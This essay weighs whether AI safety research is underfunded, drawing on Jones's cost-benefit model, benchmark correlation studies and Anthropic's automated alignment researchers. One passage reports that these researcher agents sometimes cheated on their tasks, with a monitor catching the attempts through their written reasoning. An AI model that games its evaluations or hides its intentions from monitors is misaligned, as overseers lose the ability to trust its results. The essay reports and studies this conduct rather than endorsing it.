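AI safety gets too little money if the next dollar would do more good there than in its present use, and no ratio of capability spending to safety spending measures that. Suppose AI companies doubled their spending on computing for capability research from $42 billion a year to $84 billion. If safety spending stayed at $5 billion, the ratio would rise from about 8 to 1 to about 17 to 1, but an extra safety researcher would discover as much as before. The extra capability spending could still matter, because dangerous systems might arrive sooner and leave less time to use the discoveries.

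### The neglectedness argument

People who argue from the ratio that safety work is underfunded usually assume diminishing returns. The first researchers on a problem take the most promising ideas, and later ones work on what is left. In the simplest version of this assumption, every doubling of spending achieves the same amount. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion then helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, so an extra dollar does twice as much good at $5 billion as at $10 billion.

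*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, posted on a discussion forum, puts capability spending at 1,000 times alignment spending and asks for more alignment funding. It suggests that to reject this request, a person would have to be 99.999 percent sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Given that ratio, a large percentage increase in alignment funding would cost little compared with what the industry spends, but the ratio isn't evidence that the increase would achieve anything.

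Diminishing returns are also only an assumption. A field may be small because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Some experiments are worthless below a certain size, so a team that needs $50 million of computing power may gain nothing from $5 million. In both cases the field would look neglected, and a modest increase in funding would be wasted.

A better reason to expect too little safety work is that AI companies would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes how the market can still encourage safety work. Businesses that build products on an AI model lose money when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This could work well for leaked customer data or bad legal advice, but it works badly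 for extinction because a company can't lose more than everything it owns, however much harm its model does.

Companies also can't keep all the benefits of the safety research they pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory research is probably undersupplied because it costs a lot at the start and others can use the results. The problem is smaller for minor improvements to established techniques, which make up much of AI safety research. These arguments could be right even if safety got half of all research money, and they don't show how large any shortfall is.

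### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right amount of spending. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Americans could reasonably pay 5 to 10 percent of their income every year to remove it.

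That is what removing the whole risk would be worth, but nobody offers to do that. Jones therefore adds a term for how well the spending works:

*safety spending ÷ other consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. At 0.01, 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. He values a life at about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 0.01, the 1 percent risk and 180 gives 1.8 percent.

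His full model replaces the single guess about effectiveness with two. Half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The danger arrives once, after ten years. With a risk of 1 percent, the model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
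|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1 percent of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

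### A problem with the ten years

The shares in the table are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch appears to come from the units of time in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model compares ten years of spending with a life worth 180 single years of consumption. The same life is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption. With that change, a risk has to be ten times as large to justify the same spending. The recommended spending would then be 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent, 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent, and nothing for a risk of 1 percent.

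The short formula has the same problem. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person in total. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person per year, or $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans. This is far below Jones's $310 billion but still about seven times the broad estimate of $5 billion for all current safety spending.

### Effectiveness drives the result

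For a risk of 1 percent, the recommended spending is now $34 billion a year under the short formula and nothing under the full model. The results differ because the assumptions about diminishing returns differ. The first few billion dollars achieve far more than later billions in the short formula, but hardly any more in the full model.

Doubling safety spending from $5 billion to $10 billion a year for a decade would cost an extra $50 billion. With each life valued at $10 million, Americans would gain if this lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.0015 percentage points. The short formula implies a reduction of about 0.007 points, almost five times what is needed, while the full model implies about 0.0006 points, less than half of what is needed.

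Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Government agencies have a standard figure for the value of a life, and surveys give at least a rough idea of how large experts think the risk is, but there is no comparable evidence on how much safety spending lowers it. Jones prints a question mark after his 0.01. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, prints two above the same number in his slides on the paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*

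Another economic model shows why willingness to pay isn't enough to establish that safety work is underfunded. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that even if the risk is about 1 percent, the low figure Yann LeCun accepts, society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the money would guarantee a good outcome. It gives the highest price worth paying for complete safety, while real research offers only a chance of partial safety.

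### Counting other people

Jones's baseline assumes that people care only about their own lives. A later extension of the model adds concern for strangers and estimates the strength of that concern from the part of foreign aid that saves lives. If countries make some sacrifice to save a few strangers, they should also be willing to make one to protect everyone. The extension raises the recommended spending from Jones's 1.8 percent of GDP to 4 percent. Because it builds on the baseline figure, the caution about ten-year periods applies to it too.

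The philosophers Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that governments can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the interests of distant generations. They object that an argument based on those generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government couldn't impose.

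Concern for others can also count against spending on AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's model. At that price, the extra $50 billion would save 10 million people. If spent on AI safety instead, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many people in expectation. That is 80 times the reduction in risk that would satisfy Americans who counted only themselves.

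The higher standard is right for a donor choosing between the two causes, though health charities couldn't save a life for every $5,000 of a $50 billion budget either. It is the wrong standard for a government deciding whether to protect its own citizens, because few governments would otherwise spend the money on foreign health charities.

Governments may not act as Jones's model recommends. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids, which can also kill everyone but which NASA has learned to deflect. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid destroying the country by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies that it valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure.

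People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also suspects that countries leave the work to one another, because deflecting an asteroid also protects countries that didn't pay for it. AI safety has the same problem, and a country could also profit by racing ahead with AI while others hold back. Her comparison shows that underspending on rare disasters is normal, but it doesn't show that doing so is wise.

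### Work that serves both aims

Developers sometimes make an AI system both safer and more useful with the same work, as they do when they train it to follow instructions, but economic models treat safety as a separate purchase. Experiments can partly answer how often the same work improves both.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether common safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on safety, with 100 percent meaning the same order and 0 percent meaning no relation.

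Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. So a company could raise its alignment scores just by training a bigger model and then present the result as safety progress, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

This is strong evidence against using those two tests to measure safety work. It is weaker evidence about safety research in general, because answers score higher on both tests when people prefer them, and people prefer intelligent answers. A safety property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability.

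More recent studies have more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents, including one in which models read records of an agent's actions and judge whether the actions were dangerous. More capable models had clearly higher balanced accuracy (a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test) but were hardly better at recognising harmless records as harmless (0.16). A program that called every record dangerous would have scored higher than five of the 21 models on one common measure.

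The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Two safety measures had almost no correlation across 18 models (0.02), but across seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between them.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept often don't. This may mean that some of the safety tests are bad, or that a word like "fairness" covers several different things. Either way, a good score on one safety test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, training aimed specifically at safe behaviour has reduced agents' vulnerabilities much more than would be expected from greater capability alone. Companies therefore can't rely only on more capable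 models for safety.

The ratio of capability to safety spending can depend heavily on how the overlap is counted. Suppose half of the $5 billion in safety spending pays for work that companies would do anyway to sell better models. Counting that half only as capability spending raises the ratio from about 8:1 to 18:1, while counting it as both gives 9:1.

A count of everything that makes AI safer should include the shared work. Advocates who argue that safety work is neglected should leave it out, because donors and governments don't need to pay for what companies will do for profit. But these advocates should also admit that some risk reduction will happen without extra funding.

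### Can the field use more money?

Safety funding could run into a shortage of people long before it reached Jones's $310 billion a year, which would be about $280 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the safety field. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic's alignment team, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say there are "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". The leaders at the Summit on Existential Security thought talent was scarcer than money.

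When experienced researchers are scarce, some of any extra funding goes into raising their salaries. If a field's budget doubles in a year while its workforce grows by a quarter, spending per researcher rises by 60 percent. Some of that increase may buy useful computing power, but the field won't produce twice as much research. Over several years, higher pay and training programmes should attract more people, but new researchers need supervision from experienced ones, who then have less time for their own work.

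A shortage of researchers is therefore a better argument for growing the budget steadily than for keeping it where it is. With researchers scarce, money promised now for work several years away may also achieve more than the same money spent at once. But knowledge gained early is useful for longer. In Gan's model of an AI company's computing power, a regulator should usually concentrate safety research near the start of rapid AI progress, because early discoveries reduce every later danger.

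### Automated safety researchers

Funders could get around the shortage if they could buy research from AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this idea, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They studied ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving users, flattering them, giving dangerous answers when tricked, and seeking power.

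For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received a score on three to five safety tests. It then tried again. The agents could see one another's results, but not the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so an agent couldn't succeed by producing a model that refused everything.

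Each method's score was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a test the agents had not trained for. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

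Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The agents could test a method, see the score and revise it, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance, the highest score will overstate how good its method is.

The published figures can also mislead. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic says on the same page that the agents' best method on deception was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

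The cost difference is still large. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips that trained the small models.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a more realistic model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 percent. This matters because people may one day need weaker systems they trust to train stronger ones.

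The agents worked on failures that existing tests can measure. An agent can try 150 methods only because a computer can score each one. No such score exists for whether a very capable model would stay honest when it could deceive its overseers. That question is much closer to why people worry about extinction. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

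The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor, itself a Claude model, found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal their intentions, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

If the results hold up, more money could buy a lot of research on measurable failures without waiting for new graduates. Companies, rather than donors, might pay for it, since the work is cheap and they benefit from models that don't lie to customers. The shortage would be of people who can invent good tests and judge work that no test can score.

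### What supporters and critics of more funding want

Some people want a much larger share for safety, such as the third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed. Their best argument is that the stakes are so high that even slightly effective research would be worth billions. Most researchers surveyed in the 2024 ESPAI also wanted safety research to have higher priority. But nobody has derived the one-third figure from evidence about what the money would achieve. A company could also reach that figure by relabelling work it already does as safety research. This would be harder under a rule that counted only published safety research or money for independent groups.

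Others think safety research can't keep up with capabilities and that development must slow down. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't halve the time needed, while a delay gives everyone more time. The forum post *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* argues, however, that more funding may be the easier request. It puts safety spending at $0.1–0.2 billion a year, so doubling it would cost very little compared with delaying an industry that spends about $300 billion a year in the United States. The safety figure is out of date, but doubling today's $5 billion would still cost far less than a long delay.

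Jones's model supports slowing AI development as much as it supports safety research. His main precedent is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States "spent" nearly 4 percent of GDP on avoiding deaths. Most of that was output lost because people stayed at home, rather than money paid to scientists. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect the pace of development, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. A six-month delay could cost AI companies billions without counting as safety spending, so a society could take the risk very seriously and still spend 100 times as much on capabilities as on safety.

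In Gan's model, when capability research uses more than about 64 percent of total computing power, slowing that research to free up chips for safety work harms customers less than giving them a smaller share of the chips. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that was capability research, slowing it would be the less harmful choice for customers.

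A third group thinks the danger of extinction is overstated. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, a sceptic's essay, supports some spending, but "much less money" than advocates want, and on different work. It says the safety community believes, among other things, that human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years and will grow out of today's language models. Someone who rejects the second belief has good reason to think that much current research on language models won't apply to human-level AI.

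Such sceptics can also use Jones's model. When he lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and changes nothing else, the optimal spending on AI's existential risk is zero. The superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, so a person could accept that forecast and the model's logic and still prefer to fund work on fraud, discrimination or deepfakes. Another advantage of that work is that people can see whether it succeeds.

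Some people on both sides favour measures that improve resilience. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether criminals, a faulty update or an escaped AI agent shut them down, and faster vaccine production helps against both natural and engineered diseases. People can support these measures without agreeing on the chance of extinction. The measures would do less against a system that could defeat every defence people had prepared, so someone who puts the chance of that at 10 percent will also want to fund alignment research.
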